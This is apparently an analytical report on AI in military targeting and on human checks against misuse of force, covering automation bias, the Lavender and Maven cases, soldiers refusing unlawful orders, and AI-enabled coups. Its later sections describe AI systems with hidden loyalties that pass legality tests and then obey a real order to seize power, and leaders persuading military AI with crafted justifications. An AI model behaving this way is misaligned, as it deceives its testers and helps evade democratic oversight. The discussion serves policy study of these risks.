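| Errors that pass if reviewers catch half | 50 | 500 |
| Errors that pass if reviewers catch a fifth | 80 | 800 |

With the larger workload, 500 errors pass even if reviewers catch the same share of errors in 29 seconds as they did in almost five minutes. They probably catch a smaller share, and if they catch only a fifth, 800 pass.

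The short times in the table are plausible. A senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes.

A headquarters could hire 90 more reviewers and restore the 288 seconds, but if they still catch only half the errors, 500 will pass. If it instead has a second person check everything, and that person catches half of the remaining errors independently of the first, 250 will pass. But two people who read the same label on the same screen will tend to miss the same errors.

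Reviewers can make better use of limited time by spending more of it on the difficult cases. If 9,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are vehicles in open desert and get 10 seconds each, the other 1,000 can get 198 seconds each. Somebody still has to sort the cases correctly, though, and a building wrongly labelled as military could easily be put among the simple ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to abort an obviously mistaken attack. The requirement would do very little to limit approvals from a target list, because ten reviewers spending five seconds on each entry could approve 57,600 entries in an eight-hour shift.

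### Automation bias

Even with enough time, people tend to rely too much on automated systems, sometimes despite contrary evidence. This tendency is called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. In one of its examples, which involved neither AI nor haste, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because managers believed a faulty accounting system, although it was very unlikely that so many of them were thieves.

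*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. The participants were about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten harder rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds to identify a plane whose features were partly or entirely hidden.

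In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they probably changed their answers considerably more often when it disagreed.

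The researchers estimated that participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on its advice 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. People who know a little about a subject often overestimate how much they understand, which may explain why the middle group trusted AI the most. Confidence also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

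When the researchers described the adviser as well trained, people switched more often on a human's advice than on an AI's. The AI was more persuasive only when the adviser was described as still in training.

The experiment can't show how soldiers behave at war, because the participants were members of the public doing one task in which a mistake would kill nobody. Changing an answer is also right when the advice is correct. But participants formed their own opinion before they heard the adviser's, while a Maven analyst sees the yellow box from the start. An army could likewise have analysts record a judgment before they see the software's output, at least for the targets where an error would be worst.

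The study also gives some reason to think training helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the AI's corrections, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. An inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025). Soon afterwards another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

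The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off since the 1970s, explained that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army came to trust the automatic mode too much, and then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

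The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Commanders responded by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look.

That check led to the shootdown of the F-18. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile where the radar had reported one, and the launcher's missile hit the F-18.

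False alarms were likely to outnumber real attacks. In the first 30 days of combat, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. As an illustration, if the system had recognised every missile and mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than four times in five.

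Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also found that people are very bad at watching a screen for hours while almost nothing happens and then intervening correctly within seconds, which is the job that automation leaves them. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley still thought the training was too short when he wrote.

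Stricter approval also created a risk. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this made the system unusable in combat. No more missiles came, but a battery under heavy attack might have been unable to defend itself in time.

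### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it while knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quoted two of the officers. One said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were always waiting. The other said that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and that he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

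The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. These statements directly contradict the officers' account of what the system does. The military also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target individually. Both that statement and the officers' account of how long analysts spent could be true, because analysts may not have followed the rules. The officers' testimony is serious, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to check it against the system or its records.

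If the officer's account is accurate, a shortage of time doesn't fully explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each target. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and at that rate even 60 would take only 20 minutes. He may have had many other duties, felt pressure to clear the queue, or seen that nobody expected more of him. Adding reviewers might not have made the checks longer.

Hill and Gerras expect people who approve strikes under pressure to improvise, perhaps by bundling many recommendations into one decision, deferring to the software, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. The official procedure would still include a person, but that person would know less and less about what they were approving. Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval may be unworkable in very fast wars and that weapons able to kill without it are probably inevitable.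 A government could instead limit how many recommendations its staff must handle, though it would then give up some targets.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. US forces reportedly used Claude through Maven. These facts show that AI played a large part in the campaign, but they don't show how long anyone spent on a given target. Planners may have prepared and reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier.

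On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times said the strike killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried it out.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter and that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. Someone checking the building before the strike could have found public evidence that it was a school.

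It is not publicly known whether AI had any part in choosing this target, who approved the strike, what was on their screen, or when anyone had last checked the site's status. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had helped to identify the school. By mid-September the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

The public evidence doesn't show whether AI was to blame for the deaths in Minab. Reports of outdated data don't settle the question, because an old military label can remain in a paper file as easily as in a database. Software might have repeated a human error, or had nothing to do with the target. It might also have helped prevent the strike if someone had used it to look for changes at old sites. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment has noted that AI can verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. A new wall between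 a building and a base is the kind of change it could flag.

### Whether human judgment is better

The case for human approval rests on the assumption that a person will notice some of the machine's errors without adding too many of their own. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, disputed that assumption in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute.

Santoro imagines soldiers who have a report of a threat involving a white van and then see one. They have to judge it by how it moves, when it arrived and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers could in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened, which is a poor basis for killing someone. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for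 a model by arguing that a situation no one has seen before will confuse a person too.

Santoro wants commanders to decide in advance how to balance two kinds of error, missing a real threat and attacking a harmless van, because soldiers under pressure will each weigh them differently. A system could then apply the same standard every time. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of second-guessing individual attacks.

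Machines have sometimes been more reliable than the people operating them. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies that part better than they do.

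But a catapult launch is much the same each time, and everyone on deck can see at once whether it worked, so engineers can learn exactly how good the computer is. The results of an air strike are seldom so clear. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The software has changed a great deal since then, and whether it or a person is more accurate depends on the task and the version.

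People can also have information that the system lacks. In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A model could perhaps be trained to recognise panic, but only with enough examples and a camera close enough to show the man's face.

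Santoro's argument is strongest against an approver who has no more information than the machine and only seconds to use it, and it doesn't apply to one who has another source and several minutes. He proposes that operators vigilantly monitor the whole system, but Hawley found that people are very bad at staying vigilant. Operators could do it better if they received regular reports on which strikes had hit the wrong target.

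### Who answers for a mistake

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, a problem often called the responsibility gap. Suppose such a weapon chooses to attack soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers can say they warned everyone it might behave unpredictably. The commander who launched it didn't choose the target and couldn't control the choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

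The usual reply draws on command responsibility, the rule in the laws of war that commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. By analogy, a commander who chooses to send an unpredictable weapon over a town can be held responsible for that choice, since being unable to foresee what the weapon would do was a reason not to launch it.

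Holding commanders responsible for strikes recommended by machines seems largely right, ethically, to many people who would let commanders use such weapons only where they understand them. It is harder to do in law, because the doctrine of command responsibility concerns crimes by people and a machine can't commit one. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, and a commander who had read a favourable test report could reasonably claim not to have known better.

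A gap in responsibility may remain even when a named person approves a strike recommended by Maven. If that person had 29 seconds and a false label, they could make much the same complaint as Sparrow's commander, that they are being blamed for something they couldn't control. This happened to some extent after the F-18 shootdown. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it thought he should have seen the mistake and aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

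Santoro would spread responsibility along the whole chain and grade it as military justice already does, distinguishing honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who hid a known fault would bear more responsibility than an engineer who followed the rules, and so would an official who bought a system without checking it. On this approach, if a headquarters gave ten reviewers 10,000 recommendations a shift, the officer who set that workload would be more responsible than a reviewer who missed one error.

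### The September hearing and the civilian-harm programme

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, opened a hearing on 16 September 2026 with Ellison's story. Military Times reported that the witnesses focused on whether a person who formally approves a strike really controls it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said that AI had cut the time needed for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could catch a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted tests to use realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system.

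Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that a small change in a statistical model's input can substantially alter its output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system recommended a target. He asked for more training, especially for people who work in targeting and intelligence. Feldstein reminded the commission that people set the rules. If commanders accept a certain number of civilian deaths for a given target, the software works within that limit.

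The witnesses had little data on how often American approvers miss errors, and Feldstein questioned how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of thousands of strikes. He wanted it to review the strikes afterwards to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed a smaller step, in which the Pentagon would state whether AI was involved in each incident in the annual report on civilian casualties it already sends Congress.

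The Pentagon has been losing people and tools for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It adopted a plan for this work in 2022 and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training, which federal law requires it to operate. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed how the department was carrying out the plan and reported in May 2026 that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

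These findings concern civilian harm in general and don't show that AI made anything worse. But the lost staff and data could have helped measure how often AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people. If a commander knew, for example, that 3% of last month's recommended targets were wrong and that most of the errors involved outdated building labels, they could tell reviewers to focus on buildings. Without that information, the commander has to guess how much checking is enough.

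## Soldiers and officials who can refuse an order

A reviewer with enough time might notice that a target is a school, but that doesn't help if the commander already knows and wants to attack it anyway. The people ordered to carry out the attack can still stop it by refusing to take part.

A ruler needs other people's cooperation to use force. Someone has to pass on the order, open the armoury, fly the helicopters and stand in front of the crowd, and the order can fail at any of these points. Open refusal is rare because people who refuse can lose their careers or their lives. Soldiers and officials can more safely delay, for example by asking for the order in writing or reporting that the road is blocked. They can also leak the plan to a journalist or a legislator. A leak may come too late to stop the operation, but it can lead to trials that later commanders will remember.

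### What the law asks of soldiers

Armies can't function if soldiers debate every order, so military law punishes disobedience and generally presumes that orders are lawful. But since the trials of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, a superior's order has not automatically excused a war crime. Under the usual compromise, soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who obeyed an order that wasn't obviously illegal may have a defence. The statute of the International Criminal Court treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

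Countries differ on which orders a soldier may refuse. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only if the ordered act is clearly unlawful, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and be of some use to the service. A German soldier could therefore refuse a degrading order that an American might have to obey.

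The duty to refuse is clearest when the ordered act is itself a crime, and harder to apply when only the order's purpose is criminal. Flying soldiers across a capital city is usually routine, but it can also be part of an insurrection, and the pilots may not know which it is.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, acting on faulty intelligence that an enemy unit was there. They found civilians instead, mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 of them, according to *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025).

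Hugh Thompson, a warrant officer, was circling the village in a helicopter. He landed several times to help the villagers and confronted William Calley, a lieutenant commanding soldiers on the ground. Thompson said the people looked like civilians and nobody had fired on the Americans. Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to bring people out of a bunker himself, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

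Thompson was in an unusually good position to refuse. He could see from the air that there was no battle, he didn't belong to Calley's unit, and he had an armed crew who backed him. A rifleman on the ground had Calley beside him and friends who were already shooting. Thompson arrived too late to save many of the villagers, although Probasco and Jang think the massacre would have been worse without him.

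The Army tried to cover up the killings, but failed after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about them from men who were there, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon in 1969. A court-martial convicted Calley of murder, but nobody else was convicted for the massacre.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared emergency martial law, the country's first in 45 years. Troops set out for the National Assembly, where lawmakers could vote to end it, and for the National Election Commission.

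Yoon had given few people a chance to object. Several ministers testified that he told them of his decision instead of asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). An appeals court found that he had called nine others too late or not at all. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, warned commanders that he would treat failure to obey as insubordination, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law*.

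Helicopters carrying special forces needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the first request at 10.46 p.m. because no one would tell him clearly what the flight was for, and he refused twice more. According to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, his refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes and gave enough lawmakers time to reach the Assembly. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the pilots had to circle outside the city and, on a later trip, waited for soldiers who were slow to board. It isn't clear why those soldiers were slow.

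The helicopters still arrived more than an hour before the vote, so something else must have slowed the soldiers. Staff and citizens blocked their way, which explains part of the delay. Park You-soo, a security officer at the Assembly, grabbed two soldiers and held on until all three fell to the floor. He recalled in The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026) that he could tell they were highly trained and weren't using their full strength. Just after 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law.

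Several commanders accepted their orders but did not fully carry them out. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, told The Korea Times (2024) that he answered "Yes" when Yoon repeatedly told him to bring the lawmakers out. His subordinates said they could hardly get in, so he didn't repeat the order. About 40 of his 200 soldiers entered the grounds, and none got into the main building. According to a December 2024 report in The Korea Times, Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that the defence minister had called him at least ten times to demand troops, and he passed the orders on.

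Counterintelligence soldiers ordered to secure the election commission's servers thought the orders were illegal. They went to a nearby convenience store and ate instant noodles until the Assembly had voted. A superior had allegedly beaten a major who objected and forced him onto a bus, The Korea Times reported.

Some of these accounts come from men who expected prosecution and had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for their part in the insurrection, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Lee received 15 years and Kwak nine. Yoon had received a life sentence in February and has appealed it.

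### The colonel at Seogang Bridge

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee Jin-woo, became famous for telling troops not to cross Seogang Bridge on their way to the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025, and in March 2026 President Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's successor, called him a true soldier (Kukmin Ilbo, 2026). On 19 August 2026 a special counsel indicted him for taking part in the insurrection.

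OhmyNews (2026) reconstructed Cho's orders from the judgment in Yoon's trial. At 1.04 a.m., a minute after the vote, a unit of 51 soldiers reached the north end of the bridge. Cho told its commander that the mission was to drag everyone out of the Assembly, and ordered the men to put down their weapons and go in. At 1.20 the commander reported that traffic had delayed them. Cho now said that the situation was strange, that they probably shouldn't enter and that they might clash with citizens. The unit turned back. Between 1.30 and 1.40, Cho told Lee Jin-woo that the special forces were pulling out, so Cho's troops would leave too.

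Two teams of special counsel have drawn opposite conclusions about Cho. The first decided not to charge him because he had chosen to stop and had kept more troops out of the Assembly. The second argues that he sent soldiers to the Assembly knowing why they were being sent, and retreated only when the special forces were already leaving. According to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), Cho says that he first thought the deployment was a surprise counter-terrorism exercise, and that he ordered the troops to wait at the bridge to avoid the mission. He has also told investigators that his words at 1.04 only described the situation. He both obeyed and resisted within the same half hour, and a court will have to decide which mattered more.

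Prosecutors have also charged people for failing to act. The country's top military officer allegedly ignored aides who told him several times that the declaration was flawed and that he should pull back the troops, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026). He says the defence minister had taken control and sidelined him. The defence ministry's former chief lawyer faces trial for allegedly failing to give the minister legal advice.

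These cases give officers a strong reason to refuse an unlawful order at the start. They may also discourage officers who have begun to obey from stopping, since Cho stopped and still faces trial.

### Soldiers who obeyed, and soldiers who seized power

In many cases, soldiers have not refused. In May 1980, during South Korea's previous period of martial law, paratroopers killed well over 100 people in Gwangju.

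*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a German police battalion ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland, in July 1942. Its commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel able to do it. About a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

The independence that lets soldiers refuse a criminal order also lets them disobey a lawful government or overthrow it. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but elsewhere they have often succeeded with the support of only a small part of the army.

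### How the number of people matters

Suppose an order succeeds only if each of *k* people cooperates, and each independently refuses with probability *p*. Each person cooperates with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them cooperate with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Chance that each person refuses | 3 people needed | 10 people needed | 50 people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
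| 20% | 51% | 11% | under 0.01% |

If each person has only a 5% chance of refusing, an order that needs 50 people succeeds about 8% of the time, and one that needs three people succeeds about 86% of the time. Three people would be as big an obstacle as the 50 only if each had about a 57% chance of refusing. A large group can therefore be a strong check even if almost everyone in it is obedient.

The model assumes that one refusal is enough to stop the order, which is often false. The battalion at Józefów didn't need every man. If an operation needs any 40 of 50 soldiers and each has a 5% chance of refusing, it will almost always go ahead. Refusal works best when it comes from someone the leader can't replace in time, like the colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace.

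Real refusals are also correlated, because people in the same army have the same training, hear the same rumours and receive the same threats. Suppose that on half of all nights everyone believes the order is lawful and nobody refuses, while on the other half people have doubts and each refuses with a probability of 10%. The average refusal rate is still 5%. But an order that needs 50 people now succeeds about half the time, compared with 8% if refusals were independent, because on the nights without doubts nobody refuses, however large the group. An order that needs three people still succeeds about 86% of the time. Reducing 50 people to three therefore weakens the check less than the table suggests, but still by a lot.

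Whether people refuse an order also depends on what they expect others to do. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, discussed Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so in a coup they support whichever side they expect to win. A minority can take over if everyone else believes it already has the army's support, even when most soldiers would prefer the old government. Refusal can spread in the same way. Cho's soldiers went home after the special forces began to leave, and a visible refusal early in the night might have led others to refuse sooner.

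### What automation could remove

Today even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems could do those people's jobs and obeyed one leader, that leader could seize power with little or no human support. This could happen even in a democracy whose soldiers would refuse to help out of loyalty to the constitution, because the leader would no longer need them.

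The danger could take three forms. Institutions might openly build machines that put a leader's orders first. Someone might secretly build that loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

An army can end up with robots openly loyal to the head of state even if nobody is planning a coup when it buys them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable that the robots should obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which takes priority. Davidson said in the interview that programming military robots to follow only the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law.

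The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Replacing an army would also take large numbers of robots that can do everything a soldier does. In April 2025 Forethought described the necessary capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems. It also judged that hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system would have been very difficult at the time. AI has improved since then, especially at computer work, but no army has robots that can replace its infantry, and human pilots still fly nearly all of Ukraine's drones.

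An army can reduce the number of people it depends on without using robot soldiers. In the American exercises with Maven, about 20 people did targeting work that had once taken more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 did clerical jobs and couldn't have vetoed a strike, but they knew something about what the army was attacking and could have told somebody.

Software could plausibly take over airspace approval too. A program that automatically clears military flights would have let the helicopters into Seoul at once. A program that requires a stated purpose might have delayed them, but an officer could have typed in "training". On an ordinary day, a colonel who keeps asking what a flight is for looks like a bureaucratic delay, and officials trying to speed up the armed forces would be tempted to remove him.

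Automation could also prevent some crimes. The soldiers at My Lai had suffered dozens of casualties in the campaign, and a machine would not kill to avenge its friends. A machine also won't stage a coup out of ambition, which might appeal to an elected government that distrusts its generals, but it appeals to autocrats too. Hill and Gerras (2024) expect totalitarian governments to want autonomous systems partly because human soldiers might one day turn against them. Whether buying these systems protects or endangers a country depends on who controls them and which orders they will refuse.

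### Machines that obey the law

If obedient machines are the danger, engineers could build machines that obey the law instead of a person. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call this "law-following AI". According to its summary, their paper *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes that designers make advanced AI agents refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An employee whose boss orders a fraud still has to obey the law, so the boss can't avoid the law by delegating the crime. Without a similar rule for machines, a commander could have them carry out orders that soldiers have a duty to refuse.

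If this worked, it could be a stronger check than human conscience. Only about a dozen men at Józefów took the commander's offer, while a well-designed machine might refuse such an order every time. But 50 machines running the same software will probably all obey or all refuse the same order. Suppose one refusal is enough to stop an order. If the software has a 5% chance of refusing, the order succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 8% for 50 people who each have a 5% chance of refusing and decide independently. If the software has a 99% chance of refusing, the order succeeds 1% of the time. The check depends on one design, and a software update could remove it from every machine at once.

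Testers would find it hard to show that a military AI system will refuse illegal orders. They can invent hundreds of such orders, but a real attempt to seize power will come with a justification they may not have thought of. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to help write justifications that persuade military systems to obey. A system with a secret loyalty could also refuse every illegal order in the trials and then obey a real order to help seize power.

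### Who decides what is legal

A machine can follow the law only if it can determine what the law is, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree. Yoon was the president and claimed to be using a lawful power. The Constitutional Court ruled that his decree had lacked legal grounds, but only in April 2025, four months after he issued it. A machine at the Assembly would have had to obey or refuse its orders on the night of the decree. Even in 2026, with far more evidence, two special counsels disagreed about whether Cho should face trial.

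Judges also disagreed about whether Yoon's press secretary had to follow his instruction to issue guidance defending martial law. A lower court thought presidential secretaries had to do their jobs even when an instruction was based on false information. The appeals court said officials have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*.

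If the machine follows the legal opinions of the government's own lawyers, a president who controls the lawyers also controls the machine. If it has to wait for a court, it may not be able to act in an emergency. If it is trained to interpret the law itself, the company or ministry that trained it gains a great deal of power over what counts as legal.

Another problem is that legislators wrote the law for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a January 2026 paper, notes that many laws depend on concepts such as intent, which don't apply straightforwardly to software. It adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when machines do them very fast or on a huge scale. A machine could therefore follow every existing law and still do something legislators would have banned if they had foreseen it.

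A short list of forbidden actions would avoid some of these difficulties. A rule that armed robots may not enter a parliament without its presiding officer's consent doesn't require the robots to judge whether martial law is valid. Robots that followed this rule would have stayed out of the Assembly in December 2024. But a determined leader might find a way around the list, and someone still has to control who can change it. Governments could require several people to approve any change.

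### Would an army buy a weapon that disobeys?

Armies have practical reasons to avoid weapons that can refuse orders. A drone that refuses to fire near ambulances gives the enemy a reason to paint red crosses on its trucks. A mistaken refusal during an attack could get soldiers killed, and commanders would find it hard to plan around equipment that might refuse an order. Forethought reported in 2025 that designers built military AI exclusively to follow instructions and left legal compliance to the operators. Hegseth's demand for models without suppliers' usage limits also suggests that the Pentagon would not be keen to buy weapons with built-in limits.

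Armed forces already accept machines that override people in narrow circumstances. Grimal and Pollard compare a robot that refuses orders to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They think a commander's legal duty to take precautions could eventually require using AI that questions orders. They also acknowledge the danger of such overrides, since a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019.

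Directive 3000.09 already limits the time and area of an autonomous weapon's attack. An army that accepts this might also accept a drone that won't operate over its own country's cities without separate authorisation, since that limit would hardly hinder the army in a foreign war.

Probasco and Jang consider a less drastic option, a drone that watches soldiers and warns them when they are about to attack civilians. They wrote in 2025 that this wasn't yet possible, though companies were advertising software that could tell unarmed civilians from fighters. Soldiers might be free to ignore the warning, or the drone might be able to shoot them for ignoring it, as Thompson threatened to do, though few armies would want such a drone. A third design would report ignored warnings to a higher headquarters. This would leave the decision to the soldiers but make a cover-up harder, unless headquarters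 ordered the attack.

Machines could also help soldiers refuse by giving them better information. After the vote in Seoul, soldiers in the Assembly told staff they had to wait for orders because nobody on their side had confirmed the resolution, according to The Korea Times. A system could have sent every soldier the result of the vote without having to interpret the constitution or disobey anyone.

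## Legislatures, auditors and the public

In Seoul, 190 lawmakers demanded an end to martial law in a single vote, and they could see the soldiers involved. Legislatures usually control armed forces more slowly and from further away. They grant money, authorise wars, demand reports, hold hearings and send in auditors, and voters decide whether to re-elect the legislators. All of this depends on information, and the armed forces and their suppliers hold most of it.

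### Budgets

A legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon without understanding how it works, but it has to know that the weapon is in the budget. A new bomber has its own budget line, but an upgrade that lets existing software rank targets may be part of a much larger sum for computing. Secret programs appear in classified annexes that few members read.

Legislators' leverage also depends on how often the armed forces have to ask them for money. Congress funds most of the Pentagon one year at a time, so officials who ignore legislators' questions one spring will need their votes the next. The Trump administration wanted to fund much of its drone and AI program through reconciliation instead, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration put $350 billion of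 its request of about $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027 into reconciliation, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

The Pentagon argued that this money would give it flexibility for large, one-time investments, and it is a reasonable way to pay for a data centre. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring purchases funded in the annual bills. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the requests into those bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited the need for steady funding and didn't mention oversight, though annual bills provide both. By December the reconciliation plan appeared to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily.

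### Hearings and audits

A hearing informs legislators only if the witnesses know the answers to their questions and are free to give them. Any legislator can ask how often targeting software has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck, but it takes some expertise to notice that the answer covers only trials held in summer. If the error rate is secret, a legislator who hears it in a closed session can't ask an outside engineer whether it is plausible.

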